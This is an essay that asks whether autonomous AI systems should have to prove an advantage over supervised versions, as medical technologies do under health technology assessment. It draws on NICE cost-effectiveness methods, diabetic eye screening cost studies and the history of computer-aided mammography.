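# Should AI Autonomy Have to Prove Its Advantage, as New Medical Technologies Do?

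## What health technology assessment asks, and what it would mean to ask it of autonomy

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the systematic comparison of a drug, device, test or procedure with its alternatives. It usually covers effects and costs. Public bodies carry it out so that health services can decide what to use and what to pay for. The field goes back to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which published its first report on the subject in 1976. According to the European Commission's summary, assessors have to establish whether a new technology works better than, as well as, or worse than existing alternatives.

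Suppose a hospital wants software to read chest X-rays. It can legally buy either an advisory version, which marks suspicious areas and leaves the diagnosis to a radiologist, or an autonomous version, which issues the diagnosis itself. Must the supplier of the autonomous version first show that it performs better than the advisory one? A rule requiring this would demand comparative justification, meaning evidence, before anyone uses a system, that it performs better than a less autonomous alternative. A system is more autonomous the more it decides and acts without a person's approval.

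### Autonomy as a design choice

Such a rule presupposes that a less autonomous alternative exists. If autonomy simply came along with ability, so that better software was always more independent software, there would be nothing to compare except old products with new ones. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers choose the level of autonomy and could choose otherwise. Their subject is agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over several steps, choosing their own actions and using tools such as a web browser. They take one agent with a fixed model, fixed tools, a fixed computer and a fixed request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and vary only the user's role. That gives five levels, from least to most autonomous:

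- Operator: the user plans the work and stays in charge of it. The agent helps on request, and where it suggests an action it waits for approval.
- Collaborator: user and agent both plan and both work, often in parallel, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- Consultant: the agent plans and works over long stretches, asking for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
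- Approver: the agent comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password, or has reached an action consequential enough to need a signature.
- Observer: the agent makes every decision. The user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

A radiologist is an operator if the software only marks suspicious areas, and an approver if it drafts the whole report for the radiologist to sign. If the report goes straight into the patient's file, the radiologist is at best an observer. The same image model could be used in all three products.

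Capability varies separately. An agent with excellent test scores still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, as Feng and colleagues point out, while a mediocre one can run unattended on a narrow task. (They also propose that third parties certify the highest level at which an agent may run, though such a certificate would establish the level and leave open whether it does anyone any good.)

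A fair test of autonomy therefore uses the same model in both arms. If a supplier compares this year's autonomous product with an advisory product from three years ago and the autonomous one does better, nobody can tell whether patients gained from the radiologist's absence or from the newer model. If the gain came from the newer model, the hospital could have had it while keeping the radiologist.

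### Licensing and assessment

Many doctors assume that somebody has already made comparisons of this kind. In a national US survey cited by researchers at the London School of Economics (LSE), almost three-quarters of clinicians believed that a drug newly approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proved at least comparable in effectiveness to the alternatives on the market.

Licensing is permission to sell a product because it is safe and works as intended, and for a drug "works" can mean "works better than a placebo". *Comparative efficacy data for new drugs, devices not required, FDA clarifies*, in the trade newsletter The Tan Sheet, reported an FDA notice saying that the agency does not require new drugs or devices to be "more effective than existing therapies", and does not necessarily require companies to compare them with other products at all. In the United States, the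 maker of a moderate-risk device must show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market, but the new device can match the older one and still be worse than the best alternative. The LSE researchers found that fewer than half of the new drugs approved in Europe and the United States had evidence comparing their benefits and harms with those of existing treatments.

HTA normally follows licensing and is carried out by a different body. Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?*, describe it as the main gateway through which a technology reaches patients widely. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/2282 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which set up joint assessments across the member states, defines HTA by its focus on a technology's added value compared with others.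 It lists four clinical domains of assessment, including relative safety and relative effectiveness, and five non-clinical ones: costs, and ethical, organisational, social and legal aspects. The joint assessments cover only measurable clinical effects and make no value judgements; each country decides what those effects are worth and what to pay. The same division would help with autonomy, because a trial can measure how many cancers the autonomous version misses but can't settle how much a patient should care that no doctor looked.

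AI products have often bypassed HTA. Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues, reviewing literature published from 2016 to 2020, report that a significant number of AI health tools benefited from regulatory fast-tracks and were never assessed this way, especially in the United States. Hospitals often introduced AI within months of its development, before there was much evidence on its effects. According to the review, two habits of mind contribute to this: the belief that a result is better because it came from AI, and the "technological imperative", the pressure to use a technology because it is available.

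England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has since announced that it will evaluate devices, diagnostics and digital tools, including AI diagnostics, by the standards it uses for medicines. Devices will no longer have to save money to be recommended, according to an article in Digital Health. *Key elements of the HTA regulation*, from the patient-education body EUPATI, lists the use of AI software among the EU regulation's criteria for devices.

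A rule requiring autonomy to prove its advantage could apply when a product is licensed or when it is bought. A licensing rule would keep the autonomous version off the market until someone had shown an advantage. A purchasing rule would leave the product legal and only stop payers from choosing it without evidence, which is much milder and closer to what HTA bodies do.

### The steps of an assessment

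NICE (2022) publishes its procedure in a manual, last updated in March 2026. An assessment starts with a scope, which fixes four things.

Assessors first define the population, stating as precisely as possible which patients the technology is for and at what point in their care it would be used. This matters because software that does well on patients a GP has referred can do badly on the general public, where disease is rarer and false alarms therefore make up more of the positive results.

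The intervention comes next. NICE warns that a diagnostic technology may have many variants, such as different cut-offs for a positive result, and that assessors may need to evaluate each one separately. Assessors could easily treat levels of autonomy as variants too. A finding that the software works with a radiologist as operator would then not justify using it with the radiologist as observer.

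The comparator is the alternative against which assessors judge the technology. NICE wants the scope to identify every potentially relevant comparator that is established practice in the National Health Service (NHS). For the X-ray software, the candidates might include a radiologist alone, the advisory version, and the autonomous version with a second read, in which a health professional reviews each result before it takes effect. Analysts do leave options out, and *Problem Structuring in Economic Evaluation* cites a review of 38 British economic evaluations of diagnostic tests, of which only 19 gave reasons for excluding options. Leaving out the advisory version can make the autonomous one look far better than it is.

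Finally, NICE looks for outcomes that matter to patients and carers, such as survival, quality of life and side effects. Accuracy in reading an X-ray contributes to these only indirectly, because a diagnosis improves health through the treatment that follows it. Few trials follow patients from the test to the final outcome, so analysts usually build a model that links accuracy data to treatment data. The model has to cover a period long enough to capture every important difference in costs or outcomes. This requirement could be hard to meet for autonomy if radiologists who stop reading routine images slowly lose the skill to read difficult ones.

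Once the scope is settled, the assessors estimate the technology's extra effect and extra cost relative to its comparator. NICE counts costs to the NHS and social services, and measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is one year of life in full health. The analyst gives each state of health a weight, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is death, based on the preferences of a sample of the public. The weight is then multiplied by the time a patient spends in that state. Ten years at a weight of 0.8 make 8 QALYs, and a treatment that raises the weight to 0.9 for those ten years adds one more. These figures leave out discounting, which NICE applies to future health and costs at 3.5% a year.

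If one option yields more health for less money, economists say that it dominates, and the choice is easy. Otherwise they work out the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio:

cost-effectiveness ratio = extra cost ÷ extra QALYs

The ratio has an awkward property. An option that costs £60,000 more and adds 2 QALYs has a ratio of £30,000 per QALY, and so does an option that costs £60,000 less and loses 2 QALYs. Incremental net benefit avoids the confusion by putting a money value on the QALY and keeping the signs:

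incremental net benefit = (value of a QALY × extra QALYs) − extra cost

A positive result favours the new option.

### What a QALY is worth

The value of a QALY is supposed to reflect opportunity cost. The NHS has a fixed budget, so money for a new technology comes out of care for other patients, and the technology should produce at least as much health as that care would have. NICE admits that it lacks the information to calculate the figure exactly, so it uses a range, which for most of its history was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The Pharmaceutical Journal, in *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*, reported that a new range of £25,000 to £35,000 was announced on 1 December 2025, the first formal increase since NICE was founded in 1999.

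The new range now applies to technology appraisals, both new and already under way, according to a NICE question-and-answer page. These appraisals oblige the NHS to fund what NICE recommends. The government has yet to make a decision about NICE's other guidance on devices and digital tools. Below £25,000 per QALY, a committee normally recommends the technology if it trusts the estimate. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it has to give explicit weight to uncertainty, health inequalities and benefits that the QALY misses. Above £35,000, the case has to be stronger as the cost per QALY rises.

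The cost-effectiveness threshold is partly political. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* describes a limited power for ministers to set it. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*, by Lomas, Ochalek and Faria, discusses discrepancies between official thresholds and empirical estimates. Anyone who applied the method to autonomous AI outside medicine would have to find their own threshold, for harms that often have no agreed unit of measurement.

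### Why the next best option is the right comparator

Invented figures for the X-ray software show how much hangs on the comparator. Suppose the autonomous version finds slightly more disease than the advisory one but also sends more healthy people for follow-up scans, which cost money. Per 1,000 patients, measured against a radiologist working alone:

| Option | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | Cost per extra QALY | Net benefit at £25,000 per QALY |
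|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory version | £100,000 | 10 | £10,000 | £150,000 |
| Autonomous version | £180,000 | 12 | £15,000 | £120,000 |

Compared with the radiologist alone, the autonomous version looks like good value at £15,000 per QALY. But the advisory version would provide 10 of those 12 QALYs for £100,000. Moving from advisory to autonomous costs another £80,000 and adds 2 QALYs, or £40,000 each, which is above the top of NICE's new range. The incremental net benefit of that step is (£25,000 × 2) − £80,000, a loss of £30,000. A supplier who shows only the comparison with the unaided radiologist credits autonomy with benefits that the software provides at any level of autonomy. This is why NICE asks for a fully incremental analysis, in which each option must be shown to be worth its extra cost over the next best one.

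Now change the assumptions, so that the autonomous version saves a good deal of radiologists' time. It costs £60,000 less than the advisory version and produces 2 fewer QALYs. At £25,000 per QALY the net benefit is £60,000 − £50,000, a gain of £10,000, because the money saved would do more good elsewhere in the health service. At £35,000 per QALY it is a loss of £10,000. NICE applies its usual range to technologies that are cheaper and somewhat worse, so software that leaves its own patients slightly worse off can pass. (The rise in the threshold cuts both ways, then. It helps autonomy that improves health at a price and hurts autonomy that saves money at some cost to health.)

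### Three strengths of requirement

Without any requirement, objectors bear the burden of proof. Once a hospital switches the software on, anyone who thinks patients were safer with a radiologist has to gather the evidence. A requirement of comparative justification shifts the burden to the supplier, or to the hospital that wants the software, but how much it shifts depends on what they have to show.

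The mildest version requires only that the autonomous system not be worse than the less autonomous option by more than a margin fixed in advance. Statisticians call this non-inferiority. If the advisory version catches 90 cancers in 100 and the margin is three, the supplier's trial must show with reasonable confidence that the autonomous version catches at least 87. A trial too small to show this fails, so uncertainty counts against the supplier. If the trial succeeds, the burden of proof shifts back to those who want to keep the radiologist, who must find a harm that the trial missed.

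NICE's cost comparison route sets a standard of roughly this strength for technologies likely to give similar or greater health benefits at similar or lower cost. Ideally, the company presents a non-inferiority or equivalence study, and the comparator must be something NICE has already recommended. That last condition is worth copying, because if each generation of software only had to come within three cancers of the one before, five generations could lower the detection rate from 90 to 75 without any of them failing a test.

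A stricter rule requires the autonomous system to be better than the supervised version. The supplier has to demonstrate a gain, and if the two perform equally well, the supervised version is preferred. Whether there is a gain depends on which outcomes count. Software that finds the same cancers as the advisory version and frees a thousand hours of radiologists' time has no advantage if cancers found is the only outcome, but an obvious one if waiting times also count. NICE accepts that some technologies benefit only the health system, such as a test that is about as accurate as the existing one but rules out disease faster.

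The most demanding rule requires the autonomous system to be better by enough to justify its added cost and risk. In HTA terms, it must have a positive incremental net benefit compared with the next best option. Under this rule, the supplier needs evidence on costs as well as outcomes for every relevant alternative, including the cost of monitoring the system and correcting its mistakes. However, the supplier no longer carries the whole burden. The assessment body or the government has to state what a unit of benefit is worth, and at NICE an external assessment group analyses the evidence before the committee decides.

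Risk enters this calculation twice. QALYs already include average harms, but NICE also tells its committees to consider the likelihood and consequences of a wrong decision, and to seek more certainty as the effect on NHS resources grows. The risk of a wrong decision matters a great deal for autonomous software because a flaw in an algorithm, as Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues note, can affect the whole patient population, while a careless radiologist harms only their own patients.

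These three standards do not quite form a single scale from least to most demanding, because the cheaper, slightly worse software described above could fail a no-worse test and still pass on net benefit. Someone who thinks patients should never be made worse off to save a hospital staff time will want the no-worse rule as well as the economic one.

### The basic case on each side

The case for a requirement is that autonomy can add risk without adding benefit. Feng and colleagues think the risks of fully autonomous agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, mainly because small errors compound when nobody corrects them. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no correction, completes a fifty-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. If a person checking the work at a few points would catch most of those mistakes, removing that person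 needs a justification other than the software's capability, since the supervised version is equally capable.

An older version of this argument concerns drugs. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes it in a column opposing any requirement to prove new drugs superior before approval. The argument is that effective marketing may lead patients to take a new treatment in place of an older one that works better. A hospital short of radiologists is easily persuaded by that kind of marketing.

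But delay also does harm. If 100,000 patients a year would have had the autonomous version, a two-year wait for a trial loses 400 QALYs if that version is better by 2 QALYs per 1,000 patients, and saves 400 if it is worse by the same amount. Opponents of strict testing tend to think that regulators count only the harm from approving bad products. The Mercatus Center (2016), a free-market think tank, argues that fear of blame for products that go wrong has made the FDA too restrictive, and that real-world use after approval is a better way to learn a product's value. CEI's *FDA Should Not Mandate Comparative Effectiveness Trials* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, had earlier argued against compulsory proof of superiority. These are advocates' arguments against requiring proof before licensing. They have less force against requiring evidence as a condition of purchase,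 which can allow use while the evidence is collected.

Before NICE restricts a technology to research, a committee has to weigh the benefit to current patients of having it now against the benefit to current and future patients of better evidence. Economists can quantify this trade-off with value-of-information analysis, and England's Cancer Drugs Fund has tried paying for drugs while the data are still being collected. A comparative test does not necessarily keep most technologies out, since NICE recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates. That figure slightly overstates how easy the test is to pass, because a company can offer a discount if its drug looks like poor value, but a discount would not make unsafe software safer.

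The other objection is that current practice never had to pass the test. NICE chooses comparators because they are established, and they may even lack regulatory approval for the use in question. Radiologists never had to prove in a randomised trial that they were better than the next best way of reading an X-ray. Human involvement can also make results worse. Feng and colleagues concede that when the information is too complex for users to follow, their interventions may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided, and they worry that bored approvers will approve actions without checking them.

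That is a good reason to distrust any rule that assumes supervision helps. It is a weaker objection to a rule that requires a comparison, because a trial of the autonomous version against the advisory one also tests radiologists as they work on a busy afternoon. If their checking is worthless, the trial will tend to show it. The objection still applies when the two versions perform equally well or evidence is missing, because the stricter rules then keep the old arrangement whether or not its benefit was ever shown.

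## Diabetic eye screening: three degrees of automation compared

The X-ray example used invented prices, but real ones exist for diabetic eye screening, where economists have compared the costs of using human readers and of using the same software at two levels of autonomy. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. It affects about one in three people with diabetes and is a leading cause of blindness, according to *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025), a review of 18 cost studies of AI screening. Treatment works best early, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, usually once a year, and somebody has to look at the pictures. Most show nothing that needs treatment, which makes reading them tedious, costly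 and an obvious job for software.

### A result without a clinician

In 2007, researchers in Scotland estimated the cost of using software in diabetic eye screening. The software cleared the photographs that looked healthy and left the rest to people. Leigh and colleagues list its cost as $0.18 per patient, compared with $1.91 for a human grader. Engineers wrote the rules of the early systems by hand, while later systems learned from large collections of graded photographs.

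In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that it allowed to give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx-DR has separate detectors for the typical signs of retinopathy, such as bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm that uses their output to determine whether the patient has more than mild disease. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist.

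*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind the authorisation. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care offices. Ordinary staff with four hours' training took the photographs that the software read. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional images of the same eyes, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded them to provide the reference standard.

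Two measures decided the result. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Among the 819 participants with usable results, the software flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. After statistical adjustment, that made a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, against goals of 85% and 82.5% fixed in advance. (The first was a narrow pass. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity started at 81.8%.)

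Abràmoff and colleagues call these goals "superiority endpoints", but the system only had to exceed fixed numbers. The trial did not have anyone read the staff's photographs remotely, as telemedicine services do, or test the same software as an aid to a human grader. The paper cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by a comparable standard. A clinic choosing between IDx-DR and a remote grader learns little from those figures, because a remote grader also works from photographs instead of examining patients directly.

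The best argument for leaving out the human grader is that the alternative is often no examination at all. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, and Abràmoff and colleagues argue that screening in primary care needs an immediate result from a system that does not depend on an expert. But a trial of accuracy can't test this argument, because it is about attendance.

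### Singapore: $77, $66 and $62

Xie, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme*, made the missing comparison, though in a model. They started from 39,006 consecutive patients whom Singapore's national programme had screened in 2015. They then built a decision tree, which assigns a probability and a cost to each branch a patient could follow (diseased or healthy, flagged or cleared, referred or sent home) and adds up the results. They used the programme's actual cost for human grading and simulated the other two systems.

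Under full automation, the software's result alone determines who is referred. In the mixed system, the software clears the patients it classifies as healthy, and human graders check everyone else before any referral. The last column of the table uses the specificity figures that Leigh and colleagues extracted from the study.

| System | Cost per patient per year | Saving against people alone | Healthy people wrongly referred, per 1,000 healthy |
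|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | $77 | – | 8 |
| Full automation | $66 | $11 | 182 |
| Software, then human graders | $62 | $15 | 4 |

Full automation costs $11 less per patient than human graders ($66 against $77) but $4 more than the mixed system ($62). The software is the same in both comparisons. A supplier could truthfully tell Singapore's health ministry that full automation would cut the current cost of human grading by 14%, yet the ministry would still pay more than it would for the mixed system. Singapore expects to have a million people with diabetes by 2050, and screening them all would then cost about $4 million a year more with full automation than with the mixed system.

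The comparison depends only on cost because the model assumes that all three systems have the same sensitivity, 89.9%. If no option produces more health than another, incremental net benefit is just the money saved, which is $11 against the old practice and minus $4 against the next best option. The model also leaves out long-term health and the cost of treatment.

The human graders in the mixed system see only the photographs that the software flags, about a quarter of the total. The software clears the other patients without human review, so anyone whose disease it misses goes home untreated, as they would under full automation. The graders' role is to prevent needless referrals, and having a person catch missed disease would require a different system.

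### When full automation would win

Full automation saves the graders' wages but spends more on specialist visits for false alarms. Muoio's *AI-augmented diabetic retinopathy screening programs cheaper than human grading* reports that the mixed system cut grading costs by only 74%, but saved more on specialist visits than it spent on the remaining wages. Xie and colleagues warned that this result depended on wages in Singapore. In their sensitivity analysis, the automated system's specificity affected the cost difference most, according to Nakayama, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) in *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening*.

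The trade-off fits in one line. If graders correct nearly all the false alarms and dismiss no real disease, a human check of the flagged photographs pays for itself when

share of flags that are false × cost of a specialist visit > cost of a human reading

Among 1,000 patients, of whom 110 need a referral and 890 don't, software with the accuracy used in the Singapore model flags 99 of the first group and 162 of the second, so 62% of its flags are false. This example assumes that a human reading costs $20 and a specialist visit $58. These prices are not the study's inputs. With software costs set at zero, they reproduce the gaps of $11 and $4 between the study's totals, but not the totals themselves. Having a human read the 261 flagged cases costs about $5,200 and prevents 158 needless visits, which would cost about $9,200. The human check therefore saves about $4,000, or $4 a patient.

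On these assumptions, and with everything else unchanged, full automation would draw level if a specialist visit cost $33 instead of $58, if a human reading cost $35, or if the software's specificity rose from 81.8% to about 94%.

Specificity is the figure most likely to have changed since 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* covers three trials of a later system, AEYE-DS, again judged against fixed performance goals. In the first trial, specificity was 91.4% and about 40% of the flags were false. At that rate and the prices assumed above, checking a flag would save about $23 in visits and cost $20 in grader time, so the savings would barely exceed the cost. Singapore's conclusion may already be out of date for the best software, at least with patients and photographs like those in the trial.

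### England: which human reader to remove

In the English pathway, a first-level grader reads every patient's photographs, a second-level grader checks those with signs of disease, and a third settles disagreements. In *Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software*, Tufail, Rudisill and colleagues ran commercial software on photographs of 20,258 consecutive patients screened by a London hospital in 2012 and 2013, and modelled two ways of using it. As a replacement, the software took over from the first-level grader and passed the cases it flagged to the second level. As a filter, it ran before the first-level grader, who read only the cases it flagged. People graded the flagged cases under both options, so neither was full automation.

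Replacing the first-level grader with software saved more than using the software as a filter before the grader. With Retmarker, replacement saved about $167,000 of the $795,000 cost of manual grading, and the filter saved $137,000. The first-level grader's extra look after the filter added cost and hardly changed how the model classified patients. For a second product, EyeArt, Tufail and colleagues report savings of $102,000 from replacement and $63,000 from the filter. However, the total cost they print for EyeArt as a filter implies a saving of $120,000, which would make the filter cheaper than replacement, so the finding is more reliable for Retmarker.

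The cheapest design in both studies has software read the photographs first and people check what it flags, although England at first seems to favour more automation and Singapore less. England could not have automated further because the software was not accurate enough. EyeArt caught 93.8% of the cases that needed referral, but it also flagged 80% of the people who had no retinopathy, and without graders it would have sent them all to hospital. With graders, it still saved money. Retmarker flagged 47% of the people without retinopathy and caught only 85% of the referable cases. A third product, iGradingM, classified every set of photographs as diseased or unreadable.

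IDx-DR was going to be in this comparison, but its maker withdrew, citing commercial reasons. A decade later, researchers invited 25 companies to have their systems tested on 1.2 million London photographs, and only eight accepted, according to The Ophthalmologist's *World-first platform sets new standard for fair and transparent AI evaluation*. Their systems' detection rates ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%. Buyers would want to know how the other 17 companies' systems perform, and if the comparison had been compulsory, those companies could not have declined without giving up the market.

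### Newer cost studies

Of the 18 economic studies that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, 13 favoured AI. Nearly all of them compared software with people, but the human alternative varied widely. Software can save money much more easily when it replaces an appointment than when it replaces a grader at a screen. A Norwegian pilot from 2024 and a US study from 2025 put the cost of seeing an eye-care professional at $164 and $172, while human grading in the London study cost $39 a patient.

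Lin, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Community-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Screening in Urban China*, compared AI with the harder comparator, manual grading, within a telemedicine programme in Shanghai. Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2023) report in *Is Artificial Intelligence the Cost-Saving Lens to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* that AI cost $83 less per person than manual grading but yielded 0.005 fewer QALYs. That is roughly $15,000 saved for each QALY lost, below the $22,600 that the researchers required, so manual grading was more cost-effective. The researchers assumed that human graders never made a mistake, which is generous. Even so, AI would have been more cost-effective if 7.5% more patients had followed up their referrals.

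Other models favour software more clearly. A Thai model, also in the review by Rizvi and colleagues, found that AI cost very slightly less than human graders and produced slightly more health. Several of its authors had financial ties to Google, which developed the software. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in rural China* found that AI cost less than screening by ophthalmologists and produced 0.31 more QALYs. But in the same model, screening by ophthalmologists produces only about 0.02 more QALYs than no screening, which is hard to believe.

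The cost of false alarms varies by country. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence*, modelled 1,100 combinations of sensitivity and specificity for China. Software with 96.9% sensitivity and 80.3% specificity offered the best value, ahead of a technically more accurate version that raised fewer false alarms but missed more disease. In Singapore, by contrast, a specificity of about 80% kept full automation from being the best option.

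### Attendance and follow-up

All these models need an assumption about how many patients turn up for treatment, but most either left attendance out or assumed it was the same for software and human screening. Attendance can matter much more than small differences in accuracy. If one system detects 95 of 100 cases and 18% of those patients attend the clinic, about 17 get treated. If another detects only 85 but 36% attend, about 31 get treated.

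Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomised 164 Americans aged 8 to 21. One group had an autonomous AI examination during a visit to their diabetes clinic. The other was referred to an eye-care provider and heard a scripted talk about why the examination mattered. Within six months, all 81 in the AI group had completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the control group.

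The trial's second result needs more care, because one of the two groups it compares had a better reason to see an eye-care provider. Of the 25 young people whom the software flagged, 16 (64%) went to see one, having just heard that something was wrong with their eyes. The paper compares this with 22% for the control group. The 22% is the same 18 people again, out of everyone referred for a routine check, and none of the 18 turned out to have the disease.

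A larger trial in Tanzania avoids this problem by comparing patients with referable disease in both groups. It enrolled 2,378 people, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Of those with referable disease, 35.9% in the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% under standard screening. They attended after an average of 10.9 days, compared with 36.9 under standard screening. The AI group got results immediately and counselling in person, while the others heard by telephone weeks later.

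The trial changed the reader, the waiting time and the counselling all at once, so it is unclear how much of this gain came from autonomy. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a smaller trial in Rwanda that comes closer to separating these factors. Software flagged all 275 participants, and the researchers then randomised them to hear immediately or wait for human grading. Attendance was 51.5% among those who heard immediately and 39.6% among those who waited. Speed probably accounts for much of the benefit. Autonomy is one way to achieve that speed, and an on-call grader who answered within ten minutes might be another, if a health service could find one.

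None of the three trials included that option. Wolf and colleagues considered and rejected remote human reading as their comparator, partly because its quality varies between networks and partly because nobody had validated it against patient outcomes. They recommend that future studies make the comparison. A health service could also combine the two designs. Patients would get the software's result immediately, and a grader would review the flagged photographs before the specialist appointment. The Tanzanian patients took 10.9 days on average to reach the clinic, which is long enough for a grader to identify a false positive and cancel the appointment.

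### Where each design has the better case

For countries that already have trained graders and a working recall system, the evidence still favours partial automation. *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics*, a 2026 review, finds savings particularly where people remain in the workflow, and says that AI may make screening possible in poorer settings where it otherwise would not be. Human graders can also notice diseases other than retinopathy. The software in the IDx-DR trial looks only for retinopathy, and it did not flag six of the 11 participants who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

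The case for full automation is strongest where graders are scarce or results take weeks, as in Tanzania, whose health ministry has committed to using AI diagnostics in several regions. But the case does not extend to every product. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports meaningful differences in performance among four commercial systems tested on Tanzanian patients.

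Scotland's screening service has used automated grading for more than a decade, but England's national programme has yet to accept even partial automation. In May 2026, the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend automated grading, but it opened a consultation on the evidence (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Optometry Today's *UK National Screening Committee consults on use of AI* (2026) reports that the new evidence suggests some systems are as effective as human graders, which would satisfy a test requiring software to be no worse than people. Whether to keep a human grader behind the software is a separate comparison that depends on the cost of a false alarm in an English eye clinic.

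## Mammography: software adopted without comparison, then tested in trials

England has kept software out of diabetic eye screening while it consults on the evidence. In the United States, by contrast, software for marking mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening, reached millions of women before anyone had published a large study of whether radiologists did better with it, and by then its use was hard to stop.

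### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Computer-aided detection marks the areas of a mammogram that look suspicious. The radiologist examines the marks and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. This is about as little autonomy as software can have, so a rule that covered only autonomous systems would not have applied to it.

The FDA approved computer-aided detection in 1998, based on promising results with sets of test images. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that three years later, radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Congress then required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to cover it, and in 2002 Medicare raised the fee. By 2008, radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening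 mammograms. Payment seems to have spread the software far more than FDA approval did, which is a point in favour of requiring a comparative test at the purchasing stage.

### Why the early studies looked better than practice

In a typical early study, radiologists read each mammogram in a selected set with and without the software's marks. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that an earlier screening had missed or that had surfaced since. With the marks, they identified cancer in 42.1% of the readings where it was present, compared with 32.2% without them. They also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women, up from 16.9%.

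In that set of images, the software looks like a reasonable bargain. It brought 58 more correct readings at the price of 118 more false alarms, or about two for each cancer. But a quarter of the cases had cancer, and in ordinary screening the figure is about five in 1,000. With the same changes in accuracy, 1,000 ordinary women would yield half an extra cancer and about 70 extra false alarms, which is 140 for each cancer. (The calculation is crude, since those 31 cancers were unusually hard to see.)

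Many laboratory studies also measured whether the software marked the cancer, but a mark helps the woman only if the radiologist acts on it. Lehman and colleagues consider the most optimistic estimate, that the software helps radiologists find 20% more cancers, or about one more per 1,000 women. The radiologist would have to pick out that one useful mark from among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones. Radiologists may also be less careful where there is no mark. In an earlier reader study that Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible lesions if the software hadn't marked them.

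### Two studies of ordinary practice

A 2007 study led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, covered 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states. Seven facilities started using the software between 1998 and 2002, so the team could compare their results before and after. Biopsies rose by almost 20%, but the number of cancers found hardly changed. The team estimated that the software led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer, close to what the laboratory figures imply at the cancer rate seen in real screening. In Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*, Fenton complained that the software had spread "before we are certain of its benefits".

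In that study, only 156 women screened with the software turned out to have cancer, too few to rule out a real improvement in detection. Lehman and colleagues had many more such cases. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it, from 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009.

| Measure | 2007 study: before software | 2007 study: after | Lehman and colleagues: without software | Lehman and colleagues: with |
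|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The second study did not show the extra false alarms seen in the first, but it showed no benefit either. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software, to allow for learning, did not change the results. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. The women were also not randomised, so radiologists may have used the software more on difficult cases.

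Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination for the software, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues put the total at over $400 million a year, based on around 26 million annual screening mammograms. The 2007 team had estimated that the software would cost $550 million a year if every American facility used it, including the cost of following up the extra recalls.

### Why it was hard to withdraw

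The FDA approved the software in 1998, and by 2012 radiologists used it on 83% of screening mammograms in the network of registries that Lehman and colleagues studied. Nobody had required the manufacturers to show that radiologists did better with it, so sceptics had to show that radiologists did no better. Each attempt took years, and each result could be disputed. The 2007 study, for example, covered film mammograms and an early version of the software, but by the time it appeared, practices were moving to digital images and the manufacturer had updated its product.

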